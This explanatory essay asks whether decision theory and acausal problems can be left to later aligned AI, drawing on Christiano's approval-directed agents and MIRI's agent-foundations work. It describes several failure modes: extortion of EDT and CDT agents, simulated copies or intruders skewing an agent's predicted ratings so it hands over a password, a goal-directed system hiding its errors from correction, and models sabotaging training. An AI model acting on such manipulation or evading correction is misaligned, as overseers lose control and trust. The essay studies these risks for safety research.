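# Leaving decision theory and acausal problems to later aligned AI systems

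## The problems to be deferred, and what a handoff to aligned AI means

AI alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what the people responsible for them want. Much of it concerns training methods, but some of it raises older philosophical questions: what makes a choice rational, how to act when somebody can predict you, whether an agent can tell that it is not a simulation, and whether it makes sense to cooperate with a mind too far away to ever exchange signals with. Philosophers have not agreed on answers, but a capable AI system would still act on some answer, if only by default.

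Some alignment researchers think people can leave decision theory and acausal problems alone for now. If people build AI systems that are competent and accept correction, those systems, or people working with their help, can work out the philosophy later. Leaving questions to them in this way is called deferral, and whether it is safe depends a good deal on the questions.

### Newcomb's problem

These problems are usually introduced with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. A woman can take two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only box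 B, and it left before she made her choice.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If she takes one box, that is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the million is probably missing, and she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so under EDT she takes one box.

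Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. Nothing she does now can put money into box B or take it out. If the probability that box B is full is *p*, taking it alone has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. So she takes both. The predictor can follow the same reasoning and usually leaves box B empty, so she usually gets only $1,000.

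Defenders of CDT know that one-boxers end up richer, but they reply that the problem rewards irrationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. They can grant that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, while holding that taking two is still the rational act once the boxes are on the table. This difference between the best disposition and the best act is a practical design question for an AI system, because other people choose its dispositions in advance.

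With these sums, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI system dealing with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If both sides cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. When the programmers make the same move they predict the system will make, the system gets 1.8 on average by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting, but a system that follows CDT still defects.

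An agent that follows either theory can also be blackmailed by someone who understands the theory. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, an AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real, and who can predict the system perfectly, writes to demand $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will not. Once the letter arrives, paying would be good news, since it would mean that there is no scandal. An EDT system therefore pays, although the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. CDT fails in a different case, where the researcher plants a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the system wires $100 million within a day. Paying now costs less than refusing, so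 a CDT system pays. The researcher predicted this, and would not have planted the virus if the system were known to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result. Their agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. They concede that there is no formal method for working out from observation what in the world depends on that output, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. AI developers therefore do not yet have a finished decision theory to build into their systems.

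### Updateless choice

In a second puzzle, the best choice depends on whether an agent judges by what it knows now or by what it knew earlier. In Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. It comes up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. The coin has already landed and the game will never recur, so paying now only loses the agent $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing.

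An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best from an earlier or more ignorant standpoint, whatever it has learned since. Dai (2009) first worked out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, as a design for an AI. The AI's program receives a string of data containing all its memories and observations. For each program that might describe the world, it works out what would follow from each output it could return. It then picks the output that does best across all of these possible worlds, including those that its observations seem to exclude.

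Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse Omega's request when the time comes, even though both would have seen beforehand that agreeing was valuable. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless decision theory*, an AI system with this kind of inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky, and the problem is relevant to any system that may build the next generation.

Updatelessness has its own drawback, because an updateless agent chooses its policy using its starting beliefs, even if it later learns that they were foolish. A commenter on Nesov's post invented a predictor called "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused to pay Omega. With the sums above, paying Omega is the better policy only if the agent, before meeting either predictor, put the chance of facing No-mega rather than Omega below about one third.

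### Influence, trade and cooperation without contact

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a person and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, yet anyone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 and show 7336 knows what the other will show for the same sum. Acausal influence is a link of this sort between agents who cannot affect each other but who reason alike or model one another. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because their choice cannot affect the twin's. Anyone who takes acausal influence seriously cooperates, expecting the twin to reason the same way and cooperate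 too. The link weakens as the agents become less alike, and how far it extends is disputed.

In acausal trade the parties need not be alike. Each works out what the other wants and provides it, expecting the other to do the same. The wiki entry *Acausal trade* gives a toy example in which one agent mainly needs time but lives in a universe rich in space, while another needs space but has plenty of time. If each infers that the other probably exists and would return the favour, each can use its surplus for the other's goals, and both gain. The obvious objection is that either could cheat at the last moment. The standard answer is that a good enough predictor would have foreseen the cheating and withheld its side. Both parties must predict well, and the weaker must have something the stronger wants, so people are poor candidates. A better candidate might be a distant superintelligence, meaning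 a hypothetical, far more capable mind that is elsewhere in the universe or in another one and has no causal contact with us.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds relies on resemblance between agents instead of detailed prediction. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives two premises. The first is that the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents so similar to us that our choices are evidence about theirs. The second is that some of those agents have different goals, which makes gains possible if everyone gives some weight to everyone else's goals. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and a co-author, 2024) gives a small numerical model. Each of a million agents can either take $1 for its own values or have $3 split evenly among the values of all million. Ten thousand of them, including the one deciding, share the same values. The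 deciding agent's choice raises the probability of the same choice by 0.002 for each other agent that shares its values and by 0.001 for each of the remaining 990,000. In expectation, taking the dollar then yields about $21 for its values, and sharing yields about $30, nearly all of it from the choices of agents with different values.

The result is fragile. If the influence over agents with different values is halved to 0.0005, sharing brings in only about $15, so the agent should take the dollar. Nguyen thinks the true ratio is favourable but calls its size highly contested. The two authors expect that much better guesses about what distant agents value will become possible in future, which is a reason to wait. But Treutlein points out that if the gains are vast, it matters more that AI systems end up with the views on decision theory that people would hold on reflection.

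### Simulation uncertainty

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that at least one of three propositions is true: that humanity is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, that posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history, and that we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

An agent that takes the last possibility seriously has to decide how much weight to give it. *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (Elga 2004) argues that a villain who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original. By the same rule, an AI system that believes there are 1,000 simulated copies of it, all with experiences indistinguishable from its own, should put its chance of being the original at 1 in 1,001.

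That probability can determine what the system does. Suppose an act would gain it 500 units of value if it is the original and cost it 1 unit if it is a copy. If the system assigns a probability of 1 in 1,001 to being the original, the act has an expected value of about −0.5, and the system declines. If it assigned even a 10% probability, the act would be worth about 49. The indifference rule therefore changes the decision. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) rejects the rule, arguing that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to produce incoherent views in paradoxical cases.

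Dai's updateless design avoids the question of which copy the agent is. The program looks for every place it runs, inside or outside simulations, and chooses the output with the best results across all of them. Someone must still specify how much each place counts, so the difficulty moves from the agent's beliefs to its preferences.

### The handoff

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI systems that do "virtually all of the work" of developing more capable and aligned successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. A successor is an AI system that an earlier one designed or largely trained. The handoff is the point, or gradual process, at which AI systems take over most work on safety, strategy and the design of their successors. Redwood Research expects that it could proceed task by task. For instance,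 people might keep making strategic decisions until later systems are good enough to take over. In a complete handoff, people rely on the systems for everything and could no longer contain them if they turned out to be seeking power.

This explains the interest in corrigible systems, which are disposed to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by their overseers, and to help them do it. Redwood Research wants AI systems to stay corrigible to some group of people, or to an institution that people ultimately run, and wants people to keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. But a corrigible agent can still have a terrible decision theory, and people can correct that mistake only if someone notices it. Redwood Research therefore also wants AI systems to be wise, meaning that they have good judgement on "philosophically loaded" work where feedback is poor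 or absent and people cannot effectively check the result.

Before the handoff, people make the important decisions, increasingly with AI assistance, and can still retrain or withdraw a system that reasons badly. During the handoff, authority is split, deadlines may be short, and the attitudes of the current systems begin to shape their successors. Afterward, people work too slowly to keep up, and most errors will be found only if the AI systems look for them or tell people about them.

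The deferral thesis holds that people need not settle decision theory, simulation uncertainty or acausal cooperation before the handoff, so long as they hand over to competent and corrigible AI systems. It claims both that leaving these problems open does little lasting harm before the handoff, and that the systems that take over, alone or with people, can then find and correct any remaining errors before they become disastrous. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has defended a position of this kind.

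Either claim could fail without the other, and each proposed counterexample applies to one of them. If an AI system gives in to an imagined extortionist while people are still in charge, and the damage is permanent, the claim about early harm fails, however wise later systems are. If nothing goes wrong early on, but the first systems to take over hold a mistaken view of evidence and train their successors to share it, the claim about correction fails. Commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done, threaten the claim about early harm when a binding choice comes before the handoff, because better philosophy afterwards could not undo that choice.

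## The case for leaving decision theory to AI

Christiano made the argument in a series of blog posts on AI control, an older name for much the same problem as alignment. He points out that whoever builds an AI system has to specify what it should aim at, and that the usual way of doing this requires a decision theory. He proposes specifying the aim differently, so that the choice of decision theory can wait.

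### From judging worlds to judging actions

The background is indirect normativity, Bostrom's term for specifying what is good by describing how to work it out. Nobody can write out their preferences in full, but a person might be able to describe a process of reflection whose conclusions they would accept. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) gives a precise version of this idea. He thought it was "not terrible" but not an adequate solution to the control problem.

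In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano first applies the idea to whole worlds. Let U(w) be how good he would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. Intuitively, a powerful AI system should take whichever action a gives the highest value of

E[U(w) | do(a)],

which is the expected goodness of the world given that the system does a.

The formula is incomplete because U only gives each world a score. Someone still has to specify how probable each world is and what "given that the system does a" means. That phrase has different meanings in CDT and EDT. A programmer has to choose an interpretation to compute the expectation, and a system that maximises the result will keep using that interpretation.

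Christiano proposes scoring actions instead of worlds. Let U′(a) be how good he would judge action a to be after an idealised process of reflection. The system takes the action with the highest expected U′(a).

The system still calculates an expectation, but over the verdicts the person might reach about an action a. It is unsure of the verdict much as someone might be unsure of the answer to a long sum, and until somebody knows the answer, it weights each possible verdict by its probability. In the idealised version, the verdict is the same whether or not the system does a, so the programmer doesn't have to interpret "given a". The person would work out while reflecting how an action bears on the world, whether as a cause, as evidence, or as the output of a decision procedure that others can predict.

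Christiano admits that this feels like a bit of a cheat, but replies that U′ helps with only one of two problems. It might avoid the philosophical risk of committing to one definition of the expectation before anyone knows which is right. It doesn't make it easier for a system to work out what its actions would lead to, which any capable system must be able to do.

He also thinks U′ is no harder to define than U, and perhaps easier. To judge an entire possible world, a person might have to think for so long that they became somebody very different. Judging an action may take less reflection. It still requires understanding the action's consequences, but the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI system itself. If an action has a benefit that the system could never have anticipated, an ideal judge's ability to spot it makes no difference to what the system does.

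### Newcomb's problem under each formula

Suppose an AI system chooses for the woman in Newcomb's problem, and U is her winnings in dollars. The evidential reading favours taking one box, and the causal reading favours taking both. The programmer has to pick a reading, and if that reading is wrong, the system has no reason of its own to drop it.

With U′, the system estimates how the woman would rate each choice after reflection. The estimate is uncertain, since philosophers still disagree. Suppose the system assigns a 60% probability to her favouring one box. If she would rate the choice she thinks best 1 and the other 0, taking one box has an expected rating of 0.6 and taking both has 0.4, so the system takes one. If a new argument later led the system to conclude that she would favour taking both, it would switch without having to be rebuilt.

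Someone who ends up a convinced causal decision theorist could still approve of a system that takes one box, if she is asked before the predictor makes its prediction. At that point, she would rate highly any action that made the system a reliable one-boxer, for the same reason that defenders of causal decision theory approve of cultivating a disposition to one-box.

But much depends on how she scales her ratings. In Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, a person called Hugh rates the actions of an AI called Arthur, who is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across however bad a collapse would be. Christiano proposes that Hugh rate actions by what Arthur knew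 at the time, and penalise a wrong crossing far more than needless caution.

The answer changes a good deal if the woman in Newcomb's problem also rates by stakes. She would rate one box $979,000 higher if she favoured one-boxing ($990,000 against $11,000), but both boxes only $1,000 higher if she favoured two-boxing. With ratings in dollars, the system should take one box unless it is more than about 99.9% sure that she would favour two. So a system that leaves decision theory open can still act very differently depending on the rating convention, which somebody has to choose. The AI researcher Caspar Oesterheld has since analysed when the overseer's decision theory governs such an agent's choices and when the agent's own does.

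### Why approval might be safer than goals

Arthur is what Christiano calls an approval-directed agent. He estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The obvious weakness is that Arthur can do no better than the weaker of the two. In chess, for example, a plain approval-directed agent plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, when it should play moves that are actually good.

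Christiano's answer is to make Hugh more capable. Hugh rarely has to actually rate anything, because Arthur only needs to predict his ratings. The imagined Hugh can therefore have a long time to think, powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh can also rate small steps, such as which branch of a chess position to explore next, so that the system plays much better than he could. And Arthur can help design a better overseer, or act as the overseer for his own successor. Christiano pictures a simple agent and a simple overseer growing more capable together, so nobody has to describe the final, very wise overseer at the start.

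The case for deferral rests mainly on how little of an approval-directed agent has to be fixed in advance. If someone builds a goal-directed system with the wrong goal, it may never correct the mistake, because it judges any change by the goal it already has. Christiano thinks the same can happen with a bad decision theory, a bad prior (the beliefs a system starts from, before any evidence) or a bad attitude to infinite quantities. A system with a foolish prior uses that prior to judge any proposal to replace it. An approval-directed agent instead evaluates the proposal by whether its overseer would approve of it. It can change its decision procedure, its way of reasoning and even its overseer, and it will look for flaws in all of them if people want it to.

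In *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up that compares the design with goal-directed systems, Christiano grants that whatever procedure finds the highest-rated action may behave as though it had a prior, including one over mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. But the agent would ask which prior its overseer wants future AI systems to have, rather than try to make them share the procedure's prior. The designers also do not have to assume that a real number can represent every value, or decide how to treat tiny probabilities.

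Mistakes in the design should also do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals only superficially, Arthur does a lazy job, and someone soon notices unless Hugh has gone out of his way to approve of hiding the problem. A system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error, since people would otherwise fix it. Corrigibility also takes almost no extra work. If Hugh wants Arthur to shut down, shutting down gets the best rating, even if Arthur believes he could do more good by continuing. The design leaves the overseer to work out how a mind should doubt its own reasoning, and Christiano does not think it explains this.

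Christiano argues that this demands less of Hugh than it seems to. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and long enough reflection would reveal which. Hugh only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what Arthur knows and how long Arthur has to think. If Hugh uses at least as much evidence as Arthur and thinks for at least as long, Arthur does as well by predicting Hugh's answer as by predicting where the diamond is.

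Christiano considers this the most important of the supporting arguments, and he is probably right, because it turns an imaginary process into one that people could carry out, with AI assistants helping the overseer understand each decision. It is also the easiest to doubt. Christiano himself treats it as an open question whether assistants can help people understand everything their AI systems understand. And in decision theory it is hard to say what the overseer would need to know. The woman in Newcomb's problem already has all the facts about the boxes and the predictor, but there is no agreement about what follows from them.

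### Errors inside a single action

A critic might say that this only hides the decision theory inside the system. To find the highest-rated action, the system has to decide what to compute, what to remember and when to stop. If its parts make those decisions to get a good result, they are pursuing goals, and the designers still need a theory of rational choice.

Christiano's first reply is that the parts could be approval-directed too. Arthur could run a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly. Arthur would then have no motive to search for actions that Hugh overrates by mistake. Approval can't direct every step, since at the lowest level a program moves data between registers simply because that is the next instruction, but goal-directed systems have the same limit.

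The other reply contains the argument's key premise. Even if the parts do pursue a goal under a bad decision theory, each internal decision affects the final action in an ordinary causal way. If a part's mistake points towards a harmful action, that action gets a low rating and the system does not choose it. The system can also correct the faulty part over time. The mistake would matter only if it caused irreversible trouble while the system was choosing a single action, which Christiano finds implausible in most cases.

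This seems right for the internal steps of a computation. Nobody normally predicts a search routine to exploit it, and a routine that wastes effort can soon be replaced. The premise gets weaker as a system does more between checks. An agent that works alone for days has far more chances to make an irreversible mistake than one that is rated at every step.

It also gives no protection when the overseer is wrong. Christiano says that U′ will advise against acting on our best guesses about decision theory when they have "recognizably repugnant consequences". In Soares and Fallenstein's scandal case, an EDT system pays a researcher $100 million although the payment changes nothing. An overseer who saw several such payments would probably recognise the pattern and disapprove of the next. But an overseer who reasons as EDT does and faces the choice only once would approve the payment and lose the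 money. The argument therefore works best for errors that people can recognise from the results and that leave them able to try again.

### The reservations

Christiano raises a possible counterexample to the key premise. Someone who wants an AI system to forget a critical fact could make many copies of the component that manages its memory and place them in settings where forgetting is rewarded. If the component cannot distinguish its own situation from that of the copies, it may discard the fact. Christiano does not take extortion very seriously as a threat to the agent as a whole, and he takes this internal version much less seriously. He still thinks it deserves some thought, especially once researchers have dealt with more immediate problems and can be more paranoid.

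Simulated copies could also distort the ratings an agent predicts. Christiano's preferred way of building these systems is supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict ratings from examples. Suppose Hugh would give a rating of 0 to handing over a password, and an outsider runs 1,000 copies of the system in simulations where the rating that arrives is 1. A system that considers itself equally likely to be any of the 1,001 predicts a rating of about 0.999 and hands over the password. Christiano says it is hard to know how serious this problem will be, but many people could have strong reasons to influence a powerful system's predictions if they can do so cheaply. (Researchers disagree about whether the copies should count for so much.)

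A stranger version needs no simulation. If Arthur learns from ratings that someone types in, he may begin to act on an intruder's ratings as soon as he expects them. In the worst case, this change in his behaviour gives the intruder the chance to type them in. Prediction alone can cause this failure, even in an agent with no explicit views on acausal influence.

Another reservation is that the question "What would I say if I thought for a very long time?" may have a surprising answer, because long thought could change the overseer's priorities or convince them that they are living in a simulation. The imagined Hugh has particular reason to suspect a simulation, since he may exist only in a thought experiment. Christiano proposes starting with short reflection under completely normal conditions, for example what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk, and building up to stranger overseers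 gradually.

This makes the verdict safer but much less useful here. The dispute over Newcomb's problem has been open since 1969, and nobody is going to settle it in an afternoon. Even with supervised learning, where Christiano imagines people spending about a week with AI assistants, he says it is a big open question whether they would be well enough informed. Early on, then, the agent would follow somebody's provisional opinion about the problem, and the better answer would have to come from later, stronger overseers. Deferring in this way is acceptable only if the provisional opinion does no permanent damage in the meantime.

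The last reservation in *Indirect decision theory* concerns how a superintelligent system would organise its reasoning. Computing the expected value of U′(a) looks no harder than computing the expected value of U(w) given a, but the system probably will not do either for every possible action. It will have to think about how to think, and its designers may need an organising principle that keeps all its parts working towards the same end. "Maximise expected U(w)" might be a very useful principle for this, and it is not clear that maximising expected U′(a) could replace it. Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory today, though he finds the case "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed".

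By the time of *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano was less troubled by it. Some researchers hope that a clear theory of rational agency will suggest algorithms that are both powerful and easy to analyse, which he calls a long shot. If the best algorithms are hard to analyse, he argues, researchers should study those algorithms, and a better definition of rationality would not help much. Current AI systems, which developers train by gradient descent instead of assembling from principles, fit this expectation fairly well. They fit *Approval directed agents* less neatly, because Christiano doubted there that searching through possible designs and testing only their behaviour could produce an approval-directed agent. He later came to think that such a search, or gradient descent, probably could.

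### How much philosophical error would cost

The design argument shows at most that people can avoid building a decision theory into an AI system. It doesn't show how much they lose by acting for years without a good one. Christiano gave an estimate in a comment on Stuart Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, a post about AI systems that learn human preferences from behaviour. His "current tentative view" was that the total loss from philosophical error would be modest over the next subjective century.

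A subjective century is presumably a hundred years' worth of thinking and experience. Minds that run a hundred times faster than ours would get through it in one calendar year, so the estimate may cover only a short period after the handoff. It counts the direct losses from bad decisions caused by poor philosophical understanding, such as decisions about how to weigh haste against the risk of extinction, what to do about the possibility of strange physics, and how to bargain effectively. Christiano did not say how he arrived at "modest".

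Christiano was replying to Wei Dai, the originator of the updateless design, who expected AI to speed up some kinds of work much sooner than others. Judging from the past, Dai thought AI would first speed up activities that people understand in computational or mathematical terms, such as chess and finding proofs. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last, because people can hardly say what they are doing when they do it, or recognise a correct answer. Christiano tentatively thought that Dai overestimated this difference, and said he might become more enthusiastic about philosophical research if he changed his mind. AI's recent record in mathematics supports the first half of Dai's prediction. It is much weaker evidence about the second half, because a computer can check a proof but no similar check exists for a theory of rational choice.

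Christiano was much more confident that AI control and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well, are separate problems. People used to argue that philosophers had to answer a wide range of questions before anyone built advanced AI, because building it would lock in the answers. If approval-directed agents avoid the lock-in, that argument fails. The general worry that technology will outpace philosophy remains, but researchers can consider it separately from how to do control research.

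Vladimir Nesov, who devised Counterfactual Mugging, agreed in the same thread that most of the philosophy could come after AI. But he concluded that researchers would need to know what kind of thing an AI system's values are, in enough generality that the system could represent, and so accept, corrections from philosophical progress nobody expects. Dai did not want to dampen Christiano's enthusiasm and knew of no other approach that Christiano could more productively spend time on.

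### Whether Christiano changed his mind

Christiano discussed decision theory in 2019 in his second interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which Wiblin and Harris (2019) published as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*. In an outtake, transcribed as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he separates two disputes. He thinks everyone is fairly uncertain about whether to reason causally or evidentially. He thinks the disagreement about updatelessness is largely semantic, because philosophers are asking which act is right while AI researchers are asking what to build into a machine. He says nobody should build an AI that uses causal decision theory, and that causal decision theorists themselves would advise against it because building one has bad consequences.

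This is compatible with deferral, because one can reject CDT without choosing a replacement. But it does mean that some defaults are bad enough to rule out now, which a developer who never thinks about the matter will not do. Christiano also suggests a rule for people to use in the meantime. When making a decision, they should consider both its direct consequences and the consequences of others having believed they would decide that way. For example, someone tempted to reveal a secret should remember that nobody would have told it to a person known to reveal secrets. He says that the more he has analysed hard cases, the closer he has come back to this simple rule.

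In *Mundane solutions to exotic problems* (2021), Christiano restated the argument about what the overseer needs to know. He imagines a question-answering system that can report everything a trained model knows. A model clever enough to sabotage its own training knows how the sabotage works, so the question-answerer can tell the overseer how to block it. An ordinary training method would then produce exotic countermeasures "just in time", when the model acquires exotic abilities. Christiano's examples do not include acausal threats, but the reasoning extends to them. If a model could work out a distant superintelligence's goals, its overseer would gain the same understanding. Christiano was not sure that the method worked, and strongly guessed that the final algorithm would look quite different. The argument also requires the overseer to ask the right question before the model acts on its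 answer.

Christiano's emphasis shifted in his estimate of the losses. In a discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), his post on how people could go on thinking about what they want while AI systems compete on their behalf, he rated the value lost to bad deliberation as "comparably important" to AI alignment. He guessed that easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, would lose about 10% of all potential value, and that hard ones would lose another 10%. Dai guessed well over 50%.

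These figures cover every kind of bad thinking, for all time, and decision theory is only a small part of that, so they are not directly comparable with the 2016 estimate. But a mistake locked in during the first subjective century would count towards both, and a tenth of the future is hard to call modest. Christiano thought that the main cause of the easy failures would be the ability to lock in a bad view, and called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He was most inclined towards "paternalistic" limits on some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible. He still thought that people could postpone the philosophy, but had become more worried about the commitments they might make before doing it.

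He thought waiting would in itself lose little. He estimated that each year of delay in settling space loses roughly a billionth of the total value, so a thousand years of thought would lose about a millionth. He did mention an acausal loss that could come sooner. As a civilisation grows more complex, simulating it takes more computation, and its choices become less correlated with those of some of the agents who might be simulating it. If that correlation is worth anything, some of its value could disappear while people are still deciding whether to use it.

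## The case for settling decision theory first

Christiano was arguing against an older view associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. On this view, people can let an AI system learn what they value, but they have to understand decision theory before they build the system.

Wei Dai has since listed several assumptions that, in his view, the field inherited from Yudkowsky. One is that ethics and decision theory are both unsolved but only ethics can wait, which makes decision theory the most important open philosophical problem in AI safety. Another is that academic philosophers have done badly at problems that aren't very hard, so alignment researchers can solve them while building a friendly AI. Dai thinks the problems are hard, and that humanity's shortage of competent philosophers is a sign that it isn't ready for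 advanced AI. He also admits that he may not have objected strongly enough, because the assumptions made his interest in decision theory look centrally important.

### Why an AI system might not repair its own theory

MIRI's researchers expected AI systems to do much of the work. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, limited MIRI's research programme to problems that people could not safely delegate to machines. They considered computer vision safe to delegate, because an automated engineer with poor vision could still do good research on the subject, and almost any goal would give it a reason to improve its vision.

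They also accepted that early smarter-than-human systems could design safer successors, if people had enough reason to trust the research. People would then need to understand only how to build a minimal reliable system. This plan also leaves work to later AI systems, and MIRI and Christiano disagree mainly about whether decision theory is part of the minimum people must understand first. One reason to include it is that a system with a bad decision theory can still be competent. Soares and Fallenstein thought that methods such as CDT could support smarter-than-human AI that systematically acted in undesirable ways, even if its values were good. If they were right, the ordinary pressure to build capable systems would not remove the flaw.

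*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses the idea of an optimisation target to answer the objection that an intelligent system would notice and correct its own systematic mistakes. An agent compares actions using its preferences and a method for working out what would happen if it took each action, and together these make up its target. The agent has reason to get better at hitting the target, for example by searching faster or predicting more accurately. But it would judge any new target by the old one, as Christiano's goal-directed system would. A decision theory supplies the method, so in this respect it is more like a goal than like an ability such as eyesight.

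Nobody has a satisfactory account of how an agent should evaluate its possible actions. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so a world in which it takes another contradicts the program's code. Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the action, which can give strange results. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged its hardware. Taking the best action would then be evidence of damage, so EDT could rank it below the poor one.

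The updateless theories that MIRI preferred have problems too. In one game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a person and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The AI can predict the person perfectly. The person knows this and writes 9, so the AI writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein found it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less money.

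MIRI's researchers have not settled these questions since. In a 2021 conversation that Rob Bensinger of MIRI published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, his colleague Abram Demski described updatelessness and the method for comparing actions as "live debates". Demski asked which starting beliefs an updateless agent should use, and whether realistic agents have any. Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, thought its researchers generally favoured updatelessness, but said people might still prefer to build tools that lacked it. Replying to a 2026 post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai wrote that it was "pretty unclear" what metaphysics makes sense for logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a program gave a different output. AI systems have since become very capable. If people had to settle decision theory before building capable AI, it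 is already too late, so the demand now has to be that they settle it before some later point, such as the handoff.

### Programming a theory or understanding an agent

The argument so far concerns what a designer puts into a system, but Bensinger gave a different reason for the research in *Comment on decision theory*. He explained that MIRI studied decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination revealed holes in the best current understanding of what good reasoning is and how it works. MIRI was not trying to make sure that advanced AI systems would be "decision-theoretic".

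Bensinger compares building AI without understanding decision theory to building a machine that reasons about probabilities without knowing probability theory. Somebody might manage it by trial and error, as evolution did with people, but they could not tell in advance which designs were promising or find the root cause when one failed. He has said elsewhere that the main worry was never that people would mistakenly believe causal decision theory and build it into an AI.

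Christiano's proposal to score actions instead of worlds addresses the worry about writing the wrong theory into a machine. It doesn't address Bensinger's concern, because people still wouldn't understand why the resulting agent chose as it did. But Bensinger's concern also supports the weaker conclusion that a better theory would be useful, and people often use machines safely without a full theory of them, provided they can learn from failures.

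Probability theory and game theory helped people build game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, but updateless decision theory explains little about how those systems play. It might explain more about an AI system that deals with copies of itself or with people who can read its code. Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that successful software normally exists in many copies, which makes it easy to put an AI system into Newcomb's problem or a prisoner's dilemma with a replica.

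### A CDT agent that can rewrite itself

Suppose an AI system that follows CDT will face Newcomb's problem at eight o'clock, with the usual payoffs and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. At seven, it can rewrite its own code.

If the predictor will examine the code at half past seven, the rewrite has an ordinary causal effect on what goes into box B. A version that takes one box gets $990,000 on average, and a version that takes both gets $11,000. The system therefore rewrites itself to take one box, and would pay up to $979,000 to do so.

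If the predictor examined the code at six, nothing the system does at seven can change what is in box B. A version that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than one that takes only box B, however likely box B is to be full, so the system makes sure that it will take both. The predictor could foresee this at six and has probably left box B empty, so the system gets $11,000 on average.

A system that writes one program to cover both situations gives it a split policy. According to *Son of CDT*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment and mathematics, the new program takes one box if the predictor examined it after the rewrite, but both boxes if the predictor worked from the original code. Any further programs it writes keep the same cut-off, which is when the original CDT agent first wrote new code.

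A CDT system would keep the exception even though a predictor at six would have foreseen a rewrite without it and filled the box. A system that counted this as a reason to drop the exception would not be following CDT. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains how CDT differs from logical decision theories, a family that includes functional decision theory, with a diagram in which the agent's earlier state of mind leads both to the prediction and to the later choice. A CDT agent imagines changing only the choice and keeps the prediction fixed, while an agent following a logical decision theory imagines changing the output of the reasoning behind both, so the prediction changes too.

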